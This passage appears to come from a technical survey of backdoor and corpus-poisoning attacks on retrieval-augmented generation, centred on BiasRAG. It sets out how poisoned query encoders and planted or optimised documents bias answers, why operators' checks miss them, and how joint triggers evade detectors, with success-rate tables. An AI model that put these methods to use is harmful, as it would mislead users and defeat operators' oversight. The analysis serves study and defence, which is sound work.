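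Tying the trigger to a vector made the backdoor transfer much more easily from one task to another. Shen and colleagues trained their method and the older method of Kurita and colleagues on film reviews, then tested both on a detector of abusive tweets. With the new method, the trigger had to appear in a tweet an average of 1.14 times to change the detector's classification, compared with 6.27 times for the older one.

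But a vector of ones isn't tied to any particular label, so the attacker can't know which label it will produce until the victim has trained a classifier. Shen and colleagues therefore planted eight or nine triggers with different vectors to try to hit as many labels as possible. In the better of their two arrangements, the triggers reached an average of 95% of the labels in a news task with four labels, and 67.8% in a task with nine. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on defending against such backdoors, groups this method with NeuBA, the attack in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, which also uses predefined vectors.

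The BiasRAG attacker has a copy of the fixed document encoder, so they can calculate where the target concept lies before training starts rather than guess. But the backdoor depends on that one encoder, whereas the backdoor of Shen and colleagues works in whatever classifier the victim builds.

The older attacks also protect clean inputs more strictly, by keeping their vectors close to their original values. BiasRAG's clean loss only requires the right document to outscore the alternatives, so a clean query's vector can move a good deal without much penalty.

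### Why ordinary checks miss the change

The first phase changes only the query encoder in the victim's system. The corpus and the language model are still unchanged, and an operator who recomputed the document embeddings would get exactly the vectors already in the index. Comparing the query encoder with the original checkpoint would show different weights, but honest fine-tuning would change them too, and nobody can tell from millions of changed numbers that a few strings now have a special effect.

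Ordinary retrieval tests don't help much either, because a rare string such as "cf" would hardly ever appear in them. Even a test with many questions about the target group should look normal, because the clean loss trained the encoder on such questions. A tester who happened to use the trigger in a question about another group might also get the correct document. Only a query with both the trigger and the target group would expose the association, so the attacker could publish the encoder's real benchmark scores without revealing it.

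A trigger that occurs in normal language is more likely to appear in a question by chance, but its effect can still be too small to notice in an average score. Xu and colleagues, who used triggers such as the word "author", found that only 8 of 1,000 questions in one test set and 30 of 1,000 in another contained the trigger naturally. If each of those questions scored 30 points too low, the average for either set would fall by less than one point. An operator would have to examine individual failures to see what they had in common.

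### What the altered encoder cannot do alone

Training changes the weights of a network that processes every query, so a change that moves the vectors of triggered queries also shifts those of other queries to some extent. The pump example simplifies this by moving one query and leaving another exactly where it was.

Suppose training shifts all pump questions by (−0.4, 0.8), even without the trigger. The clean question at (2, 0.2) moves to (1.6, 1.0). The manual still ranks first, but its lead over the complaint shrinks from 1.8 to 0.6. A vaguer question that started at (1.2, 0.9) moves to (0.8, 1.7), and the complaint now outranks the manual. A query that matches its document more clearly can drift further before another document outranks it.

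BiasRAG seems to make retrieval worse for clean queries. The correct document was in the top five for 82.19% of them, compared with 90.22% for an uncompromised retriever. Bagwe and colleagues call the difference minimal, but an operator who tested the new encoder against the original could notice a drop of eight points. Part of the reason may be that the clean training loss does not fully constrain how the encoder handles clean queries. A backdoor can do less damage than this, since scores for clean answers changed by at most 1.92 points in Xu and colleagues' experiments on suppressing useful evidence, although that figure measures answers rather than retrieval.

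The attack also requires a document near the target concept in the vector space. If the pump maker deleted the safety complaint from its knowledge base, the triggered question at (0.4, 2.2) would score 0.4 with the manual and −0.4 with the unrelated page. The manual would rank first and the customer would get the right answer, even though the query's vector had moved as far as the attacker wanted. BadEncoder similarly depends on how the rest of the system handles the target vector. With three photographs of trucks as the reference image, its ASR was 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, probably because the victim's classifier did not classify the last two as trucks.

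In a larger collection, a displaced query might return an irrelevant page instead of the correct one. Xu and colleagues made answers worse this way without planting anything. But an irrelevant page doesn't bias the answer the way the BiasRAG attacker wants. The knowledge base must contain biased text close to the target region, and if it has none, the attacker has to add it.

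## Planting documents that the retriever will return

A planted document must rank in the top k for the queries the attacker wants to affect (the retrieval condition) and change the answer once it is in the prompt (the generation condition). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) built its attack around these two conditions, and most later work on corpus poisoning has kept the distinction.

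Let $Q$ be the attacked queries, $a_q$ the answer the attacker wants for query $q$, and $R_k(q)$ the k documents that the retriever returns after the planting. With $F$ as the language model, the attacker tries to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[F(q,R_k(q))=a_q\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the ASR measured on the final answer. If the system would almost never give $a_q$ by itself, the ASR is roughly the product of two rates. A document that reaches the top k for 90% of the queries and changes the answer in 70% of those cases has an ASR of about 63%.

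### One question at a time

PoisonedRAG targets particular questions, each with a false answer chosen in advance. Each planted text has two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to produce the false answer. In the black-box version, the first part is the question itself, which makes the text resemble the query. An auxiliary language model writes the second part, a passage that leads the same model to give the false answer when the passage is supplied as context. In the white-box version, the attacker also adjusts the first part to make it more similar to the question.

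On Natural Questions, five planted texts per question gave an attack success rate of 97% in the black-box setting. The knowledge base held 2,681,468 clean texts, so the five made up about 0.0002% of it. None of the five earlier attacks in the comparison reached 70%.

The result depends heavily on the language models involved. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on the same dataset and got an ASR of 62%. The planted texts met the retrieval condition, filling about 4.8 of the five places in the prompt on average. But GPT-4o-mini, which both wrote the false passages and answered the questions, often failed to write a passage that worked. With GPT-4.1 as the writer and GPT-4o-mini still answering, the ASR rose to 84%. The original study used PaLM 2, which is no longer available, so nobody can repeat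 the 97% result exactly.

The attack's success also depends on which model answers. In the same benchmark, replacing the false evidence with an explicit instruction to give the false answer worked on 94% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and results may differ for newer ones.

A text written around one question may not affect the answers to related questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this weakness in its first attack, CorruptRAG-AS, which joins the question, the correct answer and the false answer in a single text. A different question that relied on some of the same knowledge still got the correct answer. In the pump maker's system, a text planted for "How do I start the pump?" might not change the answer to "Which valve do I open first?". The second version,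 CorruptRAG-AK, uses a language model to rewrite the material as general knowledge so that it affects more questions.

### Why a copied question ranks so high

Dense retrievers give high scores to a document that begins with the user's question, almost regardless of what follows. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 225 combinations of medical corpus, retriever, question set and type of planted information. Each planted text was a question followed by the attacker's material, which could be unrelated to the question, such as a made-up person's private details. Depending on the combination, between 58% and 100% of the texts ranked in the top two results for their question. When GPT-4 reworded the users' questions, the rate was still about 80% in most cases. These figures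 measure only retrieval, not how often an answer would have changed.

Xian and colleagues explain the result with a property they call orthogonal augmentation. Let $f$ be the encoder, $q$ the question and $p$ the added text, and suppose that $f(q)$ and $f(p)$ are nearly perpendicular. Adding $p$ to the question then moves its vector in a direction roughly perpendicular to $f(q)$:

$$f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)+v,\qquad f(q)\cdot v\approx 0.$$

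Taking the dot product with the query gives

$$f(q)\cdot f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)\cdot f(q).$$

The planted text scores about as high as the question would against itself. In one test with Contriever, a widely used open retriever, that score averaged 2.95, and the added text changed it by only 0.05 to 0.13.

Genuine documents lie far from the questions they answer, which also helps the attack. With Contriever, the average angle between a question and its top five clean documents was about 70°. Their dot products with the question were between 15% and 28% of the question's dot product with itself. (The paper gives this as less than 25%, but its figures for two of the five question sets are slightly higher.) The gap was smaller for MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text, with angles between 41° and 53°.

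In the pump example, the customer's question at (2, 0.2) has a dot product of 4.04 with itself, while the manual scores 2.0. Suppose the attacker copies the question and adds a false instruction that shifts the vector by (−0.1, 1), to (1.9, 1.2). Because the shift is perpendicular to the question, the planted text still scores 4.04, about twice the manual's score.

This derivation assumes that one encoder handles both queries and documents. In a system with two separate encoders, such as the one BiasRAG attacks, a copied question may get a different vector as a document than as a query, so the last equation doesn't follow directly. Zhang and colleagues found that all three retrievers they tested were vulnerable. They attribute this to the training objective, which raises the scores of relevant documents but doesn't account for planted ones. The negatives in ordinary training are irrelevant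 passages, and few of them would resemble a text written to score highly.

### Documents written for a trigger

An attacker can get trigger-like behaviour from a clean encoder by optimising the document instead. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, describe a passage that the retriever returns when a query contains a chosen word, such as a brand name, and otherwise ignores. They take a set of unrelated queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$, add the trigger $\tau$ to a copy of each, and look for a document $d^*$ that minimises

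$$L_{\text{ret}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[s(q_j,d^*)-s(q_j\oplus\tau,d^*)\big].$$

The loss is lowest when the document scores high for queries with the trigger and low for the same queries without it. BiasRAG uses losses that draw a similar distinction, but it changes the query encoder, whereas here the encoder stays fixed and the search replaces the document's tokens one by one. Some optimisation is necessary because a passage that only repeated the trigger word never reached the top results. The rest of the passage contains a command for the language model, with extra optimised text if the model would otherwise refuse to follow it.

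BadRAG and AgentPoison, both also from 2024, follow the same general plan. BadRAG uses a contrastive loss to make the planted text match queries with a fixed trigger better than queries without it. The text also contains a prompt that sets off the language model's safety training, so the model refuses to answer.

AgentPoison targets agents that look up earlier cases in a memory, and its planted entries can make an agent call a tool of the attacker's choice. The attacker optimises the trigger string so that the encoder maps queries containing it near the planted entries. The effect is similar to that of a poisoned encoder, but the attacker doesn't change any weights. The drawback for the attacker is that ordinary users would hardly ever type such a string, whereas many people type a brand name.

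| Attack | What activates it | Text planted | Headline result and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | A natural word or name in the query | One passage | Negative opinion of the named brand or person in 85.3% to 96.0% of answers, depending on the trigger (MS MARCO, Contriever, Llama 3 8B, top five) |
| BadRAG | A fixed trigger chosen in advance | Apparently five texts | Refusal on 81% of queries (Natural Questions, Contriever with dot product, GPT-4o-mini, top five) |
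| AgentPoison | An optimised string in the query | Apparently five texts | Refusal on 99% of queries (Natural Questions, Contriever with cosine similarity, GPT-4o-mini, top five) |

The Phantom row comes from Chaudhari and colleagues, who used 25 test queries for each of three triggers and ran each test three times. The other two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who adapted AgentPoison from agents to question answering. The figure of five texts is inferred from their retrieval scores. Some attacks reach the maximum score, which is possible only if the number of planted texts equals the number of places in the prompt.

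Most of Phantom's failures in this test happened at retrieval. The passage missed the top five for 4.0% to 10.7% of the queries, and the attack failed on 4.0% to 14.7%. Once the passage was in the prompt, the model nearly always followed its instruction. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried the attack on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions from files on a user's computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, so they optimised the passage on Contriever. The program ranked the passage first for a query with the trigger and followed its instruction. They showed this on a few examples and didn't measure a success rate.

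Whether these attacks work can depend on how the retriever scores documents. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, Phantom's ASR was 0% with cosine similarity and 97% with the dot product, while BadRAG's was 35% and 81%, respectively. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the query and document vectors. The dot product also depends on their lengths, so an attacker can raise it by lengthening the document vector as well as by turning it towards the query. The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, which BiasRAG uses, ranks by the dot product.

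Even with cosine similarity, AgentPoison had an ASR of 99% or 100% on four of the benchmark's five original datasets. For the fifth, a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, the printed ASR is 0% and the printed accuracy is 100%. These two figures may have been swapped, since the planted texts filled all five places.

### When correct documents share the prompt

Natural Questions is an easy target in one respect. Without an attack, most of the benchmark's questions retrieved only one text that supported the correct answer, which left plenty of room for planted ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore built two larger versions of the knowledge base, with 5 or 30 additional correct texts for each attacked question. For the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, the results were:

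| Correct texts added per question | Planted texts in the top five (average) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 11% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 3% |

In the middle row, nearly half of the retrieved texts were still the attacker's, yet the model gave the false answer to only 11% of the questions. The correct texts had not only displaced some of the planted ones but also weakened the generation condition, by giving the model better evidence. AgentPoison's success rate fell even further, from 99% to 5% with the smaller addition. CorruptRAG-AK, which is designed to make each planted text effective by itself, still succeeded on 50% of the questions with 5 added texts and 20% with 30.

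These results probably overstate how much protection an ordinary collection provides. Zhang and colleagues put the attacked question at the start of every correct text they added, which gave those texts the same ranking advantage as the planted ones. Genuine documents rarely begin with the user's exact question. Operators also can't usually predict which questions an attacker will choose, so they would have to add correct texts for a very large number of questions.

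Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, tested competing evidence with a different attack, which spreads a false claim over five plausible documents. They ran it on 108 configurations of a RAG system and estimated the average effect of each choice. Adding a second, clean database lowered the ASR by 8.4 percentage points, but poisoning that database too raised it by 11.0 points. By these estimates, two poisoned databases are slightly worse for the operator than one. Pereira and colleagues attribute the benefit of the clean database to diversity, but that database was a copy of the first, so they measured the effect of having the correct documents twice. Independent sources might help more or less.

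Retrieving more documents isn't a reliable remedy, because the effect depends on which documents rank just below the original cut-off. Pereira and colleagues found that returning five documents instead of two raised the ASR by 7.6 points, probably because more of the five planted pieces reached the model together. In Zhang and colleagues' enlarged collections, a higher k also brought in more planted texts, but for most attacks the ASR did not rise, because correct texts were retrieved too.

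### What a poisoned encoder adds

All these attacks leave the encoder unchanged. Apart from AgentPoison, which also optimises the trigger, they have to fit the document to the queries, either by copying a question or by searching for tokens that produce the right vector. Copying ties the document to one question, while searching for tokens can cover many queries, as in Phantom. However, the retrieval loss does not keep the resulting text readable, so filters for unnatural text may catch it.

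A poisoned encoder moves the triggered queries towards the document instead. The attacker can write an ordinary paragraph about the target concept that contains neither the question nor the trigger. Suppose the pump maker has deleted the genuine safety complaint and the attacker plants a fluent, false safety notice at (0.1, 1). The clean encoder places the triggered question at (1.9, 0.3), and the poisoned one places it at (0.4, 2.2).

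| Document | Score with the clean encoder | Score with the poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (1, 0) | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Planted notice (0.1, 1) | 0.49 | 2.24 |

The notice contains nothing from the customer's question, and it ranks far below the manual with the clean encoder but first with the poisoned one. It would also rank first for any other pump question that the trigger moves to the same region of the embedding space, so the retriever can return the same document for questions that the attacker never saw.

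The target loss also lowers the manual's score, from 1.9 to 0.4, which weakens the kind of competition that made PoisonedRAG less effective. Ten more copies of the manual would each score 0.4 and still rank below the notice. Correct documents might therefore protect less well against a poisoned encoder than against planting alone. The benchmark didn't test this, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers could not modify the retriever. They consider such modification often unrealistic, particularly when the retriever is closed or widely trusted.

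A poisoned encoder mainly helps the attacker meet the retrieval condition. Once the notice is in the prompt, its text is the same as it would be with a clean encoder, and the language model may still reject it. The model may be less likely to do so if the manual has dropped out of the top k, because then no retrieved text contradicts the notice.

### The second phase of BiasRAG

In the second phase of BiasRAG, Bagwe and colleagues write the documents that the altered encoder will find. They choose the text by three criteria:

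- **Similarity:** its vector should be close to the vectors of the target queries.
- **Fluency:** it should have low perplexity, which means that a language model finds its wording unsurprising.
- **Effect:** it should make the system's answers more biased.

Text consists of separate tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it by small steps in the way that training adjusts an encoder's weights. Bagwe and colleagues instead use a search that extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most promising ones. They describe similarity and fluency as the joint aims of this search, while the effect on the answer appears in a separate formula. In simplified notation, that formula is

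$$d^*=\arg\min_{d}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q\in X}S(y_q),$$

where $X$ is a set of queries, $y_q$ is the system's answer to $q$ with the trigger added, and $S$ is a score that, according to the paper, measures the presence of social bias. Because the formula averages over all the queries in $X$, it favours a document that works on many of them.

The sign appears to be reversed. Minimising a measure of bias would select the document that makes the answers least biased, which is the opposite of the attack's purpose. In the paper's definitions of $S$, higher values mean more bias. For toxic language, for example, $S$ is the average similarity between each word of the answer and the closest word on a list of toxic terms. The attacker presumably maximises $S$, or minimises its negative.

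The stereotype score averages how far the answer moves each listed word's probability from its usual level, in either direction. An answer that made the words less likely than usual would therefore also count as biased. This probably makes little difference for rare words, whose probability can rise much more than it can fall.

The three criteria can also conflict. The sentence closest to the target queries may have little effect on the answer, while a blunt biased statement may change the answer but lie further from the queries. The queries used in the similarity test should include the trigger, as they do in the formula, because the retriever would return a document close to ordinary queries even without the trigger, which would expose the attack. Bagwe and colleagues optimise cosine similarity, but their retriever ranks by the dot product, so the candidate that scores best during optimisation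 may not rank highest in use.

In their test on religion, the planted document reached the top five for 73.5% of triggered queries. Phantom's passage did so with a clean encoder for 89.3% to 96.0% of queries in the tests on biased opinions. The two studies used different retrievers and collections, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that poisoning the encoder makes retrieval more frequent. The more likely benefit to the attacker is that the planted document can read naturally and doesn't have to contain the trigger.

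## How these attacks differ from token-trigger backdoors in language models

The simplest language-model backdoors, such as that of Kurita and colleagues, tie a fixed string directly to a fixed output. In BiasRAG, the string affects the output through an altered query encoder and a planted document.

| | Token-trigger backdoor in a language model | BiasRAG |
|---|---|---|
| What activates it | A fixed string | A fixed string in a query about the target group |
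| What it aims at | A fixed label or text | A region of the embedding space that represents a concept |
| Where it sits | The language model's weights | The query encoder's weights and the planted documents |
| How it reaches the answer | The model produces the output directly | The retriever returns a document, and the model may use it |
| What can change it after deployment | New weights for the language model | New weights for the query encoder, or new or deleted documents |

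The attacker chooses the activating condition and the aim. Some language-model backdoors respond to a topic or push answers towards a concept, and some retriever backdoors respond to a plain string. The other three differences come from attacking the retriever, so TrojanRAG and BiasRAG share them.

### Location, route and later changes

Cheng and colleagues give three reasons for attacking the retriever instead of the language model. Companies often offer their models only through an online interface, so an attacker can't alter the weights. Training a large model is expensive. A backdoor may also disappear when the provider updates the model or a customer fine-tunes it. An operator who switches language models can unknowingly leave a compromised query encoder in place. The new model may respond differently to the planted text, so the switch could weaken the attack without removing it.

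The attacker can also change the content without retraining anything. In the pump maker's system, the attacker could replace the false safety notice with a false recall announcement if the new text has a similar vector. A language model that has learned one fixed output will keep producing it until someone changes the weights.

The operator can likewise delete the false notice, which removes the attacker's text from the system. However, the encoder keeps its hidden association, and an attacker could exploit it with a new document.

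The indirect route can fail if the retriever doesn't return the planted document or the language model ignores it. The attack may still succeed without the planted document, because the encoder may retrieve similar text that was already in the knowledge base. Bagwe and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 61% without any planted documents, presumably for this reason.

Some RAG backdoors, such as BALD, are in the language model instead. BALD attacks models that make decisions. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), a word in the prompt, a change to the physical scene, or a retrieved document can activate it.

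*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) also puts the backdoor in the language model, to make it reveal retrieved text. The backdoor made the model reveal text more often even when the trigger was absent. On a set of medical questions, three ordinary malicious prompts without the trigger extracted text from the clean model in 0.2% to 1.0% of attempts, and from the backdoored model in 16.0% to 19.4%. The paper's hypothesis is that the poisoned examples taught the model to repeat retrieved text in general.

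### Three meanings of "semantic"

Researchers disagree about which backdoors are semantic, even when they describe the same attack. Bagwe and colleagues call TrojanRAG's trigger lexical, meaning a fixed string, while Xu and colleagues write that its triggers can be discrete or semantic. Both descriptions have some basis, since TrojanRAG uses both rare strings and ordinary instructions such as "Can you tell me?". Although these instructions have a meaning, the encoder may be responding only to their exact words.

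A semantic-level backdoor is triggered by, or targets, a meaning such as a topic, group or concept, rather than only a fixed string. This definition covers three properties, and an attack can have any of them without the others.

The trigger itself may be the meaning of a query. For example, a backdoor in the pump maker's system might respond to any question about starting the pump. Rewording the question is a good way to test for such a trigger. "How do I get the machine running?" should activate the backdoor although it contains neither "start" nor "pump", while "When does the pump's warranty start?" should not, although it contains both.

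The backdoor may instead activate only when a token and a topic occur together, as in pump questions that contain "cf". To confirm this, a tester has to vary the token and the topic separately.

Finally, the target may be a concept. For example, the attacker might want answers to suggest, in any wording, that the pump is unsafe. A tester would have to compare many answers and look for a shared idea, because the same sentence may never appear twice.

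Some triggers that researchers call semantic would fail the rewording test because they are still combinations of strings, even though they look natural. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses the term for sets of one to five ordinary words from the victim's field, all of which must appear somewhere in the query. If the set were "pump" and "start", the warranty question would activate the backdoor, but the question about the machine would not.

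BadRAG, which the earlier benchmark tested with a fixed trigger, can also target a topic. According to *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker collects terms connected with the topic, such as "Red States" for the US Republican Party, and optimises a passage to match queries that contain them. A long list of terms comes close to covering the topic. Because the retriever compares vectors rather than words, the passage might also match related queries that use none of the terms, but only a test on such queries would show whether it does.

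### Language-model backdoors without a fixed string

Many backdoors in language models have no token trigger. In HiddenKiller, the attacker rewrites training sentences to share an unusual structure and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the structure as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. "The pump starts when you press the switch" would become "When you press the switch, the pump starts." *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that this structure is the rarest of the twenty most common sentence structures, and combines it with the subjunctive mood to form its trigger.

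Another attack, StyleBkd, rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) groups syntax and style triggers under "concept poisons" and reports that the original work called them semantic. The label "semantic" is misleading because the sentence's form activates the backdoor, and the rewriting is meant to preserve its meaning.

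The trigger can also be different text for each input. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), a language model continues each input with a sentence that serves as the trigger. Any sentence from the same language model can activate the backdoor. Since these sentences share no wording, the victim model presumably learns to recognise something about how they are written.

Syntax and style triggers may be less effective than word triggers, as *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) argues. *Pruning Strategies* reports an attack success rate above 90% for StyleBkd, which is compatible with this claim because rare-word triggers often reach nearly 100%.

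Topic triggers fit the word "semantic" better. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), a survey, describes an attack by Lin and colleagues on a news classifier. The attacker chooses two topics, such as sports and world news, and the classifier answers "business" when a text combines them, even if the text contains no specific trigger word.

An attack described as topic-triggered may actually depend on a fixed phrase. Virtual Prompt Injection is meant to change a model's answers in a chosen situation, such as a discussion of OpenAI. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) tested it with the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of every triggered instruction, so a model could pass the test by detecting that phrase, whatever the instruction was about.

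Concept targets also occur outside RAG. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a language model that answers normally unless the prompt contains the string "DEPLOY-7". With the string present, it still answers the question but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. To create the training data, another model answered the same instructions with and without a hidden request to mention whales. The backdoored model never saw that request and had to learn the behaviour from the string alone.

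Xu and colleagues describe a retriever attack by Clop and Teglia that has the opposite combination, a topic as the trigger and a fixed target. When a query is about the selected topic, the retriever returns one fixed document, which contains instructions for the language model. The whale model has a token trigger even though its target is a concept, so a semantic target is not evidence of a semantic trigger.

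### Joining a token with a group

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) trained text classifiers to discriminate against a chosen group, but only when the input contained a trigger. In one experiment, the attack made a classifier label toxic comments about one religious group as harmless. The researchers first added the trigger only to comments about that group and changed their labels. The classifier then gave the attacker's label to 97.6% of triggered comments about the target group and 97.4% of those about other groups. It had learned an ordinary token trigger, because every triggered comment in its training data had the same label and the trigger alone was enough to predict it.

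To correct this, Xue and colleagues added triggered comments about other groups and kept their original labels. The rate fell to 24.4% for other groups, but it also fell to 79.5% for the target group. Optimising the trigger words raised the target group's rate to 91.1% and lowered the rate for other groups to 21.8%. Some of that 21.8% is probably ordinary error, since the clean classifier was only 89.3% accurate.

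BiasRAG's non-target loss serves the same purpose as the extra comments, and the experiment is evidence that the attack needs it. The comparison isn't exact, because BadFair attacks classifiers with fixed labels. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the contrastive loss used to train retrievers gives weaker guidance than a classification loss, which makes it harder to train a retriever to respond to a trigger as intended.

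A group condition doesn't require a token either. When Xue and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger, the rates were 79.3% for the target group and 32.2% for the others. They attribute the weaker result to their optimisation working only on words. Their figures support this, because the word trigger was hardly more effective on the target group before optimisation (79.5%), though it affected the other groups less.

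The known attacks combine conditions and targets in many ways:

| Attack | What activates it | Target | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenKiller | A sentence structure | A fixed label | Language model |
| StyleBkd | A writing style | A fixed label | Language model |
| Lin and colleagues' attack | Two topics together | A fixed label | Text classifier |
| The whale model | A fixed string | A topic | Language model |
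| BadFair | A string or sentence structure, and a group | A fixed label | Text classifier |
| Phantom | A word or name in the query | A chosen behaviour, such as a negative opinion | Planted document |
| Clop and Teglia's attack | A topic | One fixed document | Retriever and planted document |
| TrojanRAG | A rare string or a stock instruction | A chosen answer | Retriever and planted documents |
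| BiasRAG | A rare string and a group | A concept | Query encoder and planted documents |

### Does BiasRAG have a conceptual trigger?

Bagwe and colleagues write that BiasRAG "trains a conceptual trigger" that activates on paraphrases of the protected group. They say TrojanRAG instead ties a fixed string to a single document. But in their own experiments, they added a short, rare string ("cf", "mn", "st" or "ans") to each attacked query.

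Testing four kinds of query can show what activates the backdoor. These are the combinations of $t$ and $g$, where $t=1$ if the query contains the token and 0 otherwise, and $g=1$ if the query is about the target group and 0 if it is about another group. A token trigger is active when $t=1$, a purely semantic trigger when $g=1$, and a joint trigger only when both equal 1.

| Query | If only the token matters | If only the group matters | If both are necessary |
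|---|---|---|---|
| Token, target group | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Token, other group | Biased | Normal | Normal |
| No token, target group | Normal | Biased | Normal |
| No token, other group | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Queries with either the token or the target group, but not both, help distinguish between explanations of how the trigger works. In BiasRAG's text-generation test, the attack success rate was 90.05% with both, 6.92% with only the token and 22.02% with only the group. A purely semantic trigger should have produced about the same rate with and without the token. Bagwe and colleagues report no separate rate for queries with neither. That rate would be a useful baseline, but it wouldn't help distinguish between the explanations, since under all of them the model should answer those queries normally.

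The results fit a joint condition best, though not perfectly. The rate of 22.02% suggests that the group has some effect by itself, even though the clean loss is meant to prevent this. The paper's opening illustration also shows biased answers only when the trigger and the target group occur together.

In an example in the appendix, a request to describe an American actress gets a neutral answer without a trigger. Adding any of three trigger strings produces a biased answer, with a different kind of bias for each string. The rest of the request stays the same, so the group alone can't determine which kind appears.

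The same example somewhat supports the claim about paraphrases, because the request contains the actress's name but no word for women, the target group. If the example is typical, the encoder recognises the group by more than a list of words. The group condition would then be semantic, but the string would still be necessary.

A proper test of paraphrases would keep the string constant and describe the group in words not used in training. Bagwe and colleagues don't report one. They tested a defence that rewrites queries, and the ASR was 60.80% with rewriting and 59.20% without it. This would be strong evidence for a conceptual trigger if the rewriting removed the string, but it shows very little if the string survived. They don't say which happened.

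Bagwe and colleagues report no experiments with their fallback triggers, which are an ordinary phrase or a stylistic cue. An ordinary phrase would still be a fixed string, as in AddSent, an attack included in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) that adds the same phrase to every poisoned text. Using a stylistic cue instead of a fixed string would make BiasRAG more similar to StyleBkd.

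BiasRAG is therefore a semantic-level backdoor because of its group condition and its target concept. The trigger that its experiments tested is a token.

### Broad and narrow conditions

The activating condition determines how often ordinary users will set off the backdoor. Suppose the pump maker receives 10,000 questions a month. One in 10 is about starting the pump, and one in 100,000 contains "cf" by accident. If the two are independent, the expected numbers of accidental activations are:

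| Condition | Accidental activations |
|---|---|
| Any question about starting the pump | 1,000 a month |
| Any question with "cf" | One in 10 months |
| A question about starting the pump with "cf" | One in 100 months |

The support staff would probably notice within days that customers were getting strange answers if the attacker used the topic trigger. They might never see a strange answer with the joint condition, but the attack would reach almost nobody unless someone deliberately entered the string. An attacker who wants to mislead many ordinary users needs a broader condition and must accept a higher risk of discovery. Long and colleagues make this point about their own trigger, common grammatical mistakes, and warn that a trigger that occurs too often would reveal the attack.

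Accidental activation can make answers much worse. Xu and colleagues gave the system 90 unmodified questions that already contained their trigger word, "author". The average F1 score, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points, depending on the retriever and the question set. Requiring several trigger words reduces the risk, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* recommends longer word sets for this reason.

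A joint condition is also harder to find by searching for a suspicious string. If a tester added "cf" to 100 random support questions, about 10 would concern starting the pump. With a backdoor that worked 90% of the time, the tester would see about nine wrong results. If the target topic accounted for only one question in 100, the tester would see about one, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary error. This may partly explain why two trigger-search detectors that correctly classified at least 94% of models in tests with ordinary backdoors correctly classified only 54% and 58% in tests with BadFair.

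A purely semantic trigger has no string for a tester to find. The tester could instead compare the suspect encoder with a trusted one on questions about many topics. That would probably expose Clop and Teglia's attack, but it would miss most of BiasRAG's effect because the questions would not contain its trigger token. To find a trigger that requires both a string and a topic, the tester has to try them together, and 1,000 candidate strings with 200 topics make 200,000 combinations.

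## What the BiasRAG experiments show

Bagwe and colleagues tested BiasRAG on a system that used Karpukhin and colleagues' two-encoder retriever, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR). They used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the language model in most experiments and ran each experiment three times.

The BiasRAG experiments tested text generation with BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts about subjects such as professions, gender and political ideology for a model to continue. They tested question answering with BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. Some BBQ questions come with enough context to answer them. Others are ambiguous, and an unbiased model should answer that it doesn't know. The researchers made fair documents by pairing the clear questions with their correct answers, and unfair documents by pairing the ambiguous questions with biased answers.

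They compared BiasRAG with a clean RAG system and with PoisonedRAG and TrojanRAG, which they adapted to produce biased answers instead of false ones.

### The three success rates

The study counts an answer as biased if it contains at least one word from a list. Its ASR is the share of such answers from the compromised system minus the share from the clean system:

$$\text{ASR}=p_{\text{compromised}}-p_{\text{clean}}.$$

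Suppose the pump maker's list contains the word "unsafe". If the word appears in 70 of 100 answers from the compromised system and 10 of 100 from the clean one, the ASR is 60%.

Bagwe and colleagues report this rate for three sets of queries. The target-group rate covers queries that contain the trigger and are about the target group, and the attacker wants it to be high. The non-target rate covers queries that contain the trigger but are about other groups. The clean rate covers queries that are about the target group but don't contain the trigger. The attacker wants the non-target and clean rates to be low.

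### Main results

| Task | Attack | Target group, with trigger | Other groups, with trigger | Target group, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | PoisonedRAG | 13.84% | 43.41% | 87.73% |
| Generation | TrojanRAG | 24.60% | 57.04% | 87.41% |
| Generation | BiasRAG | 90.05% | 6.92% | 22.02% |
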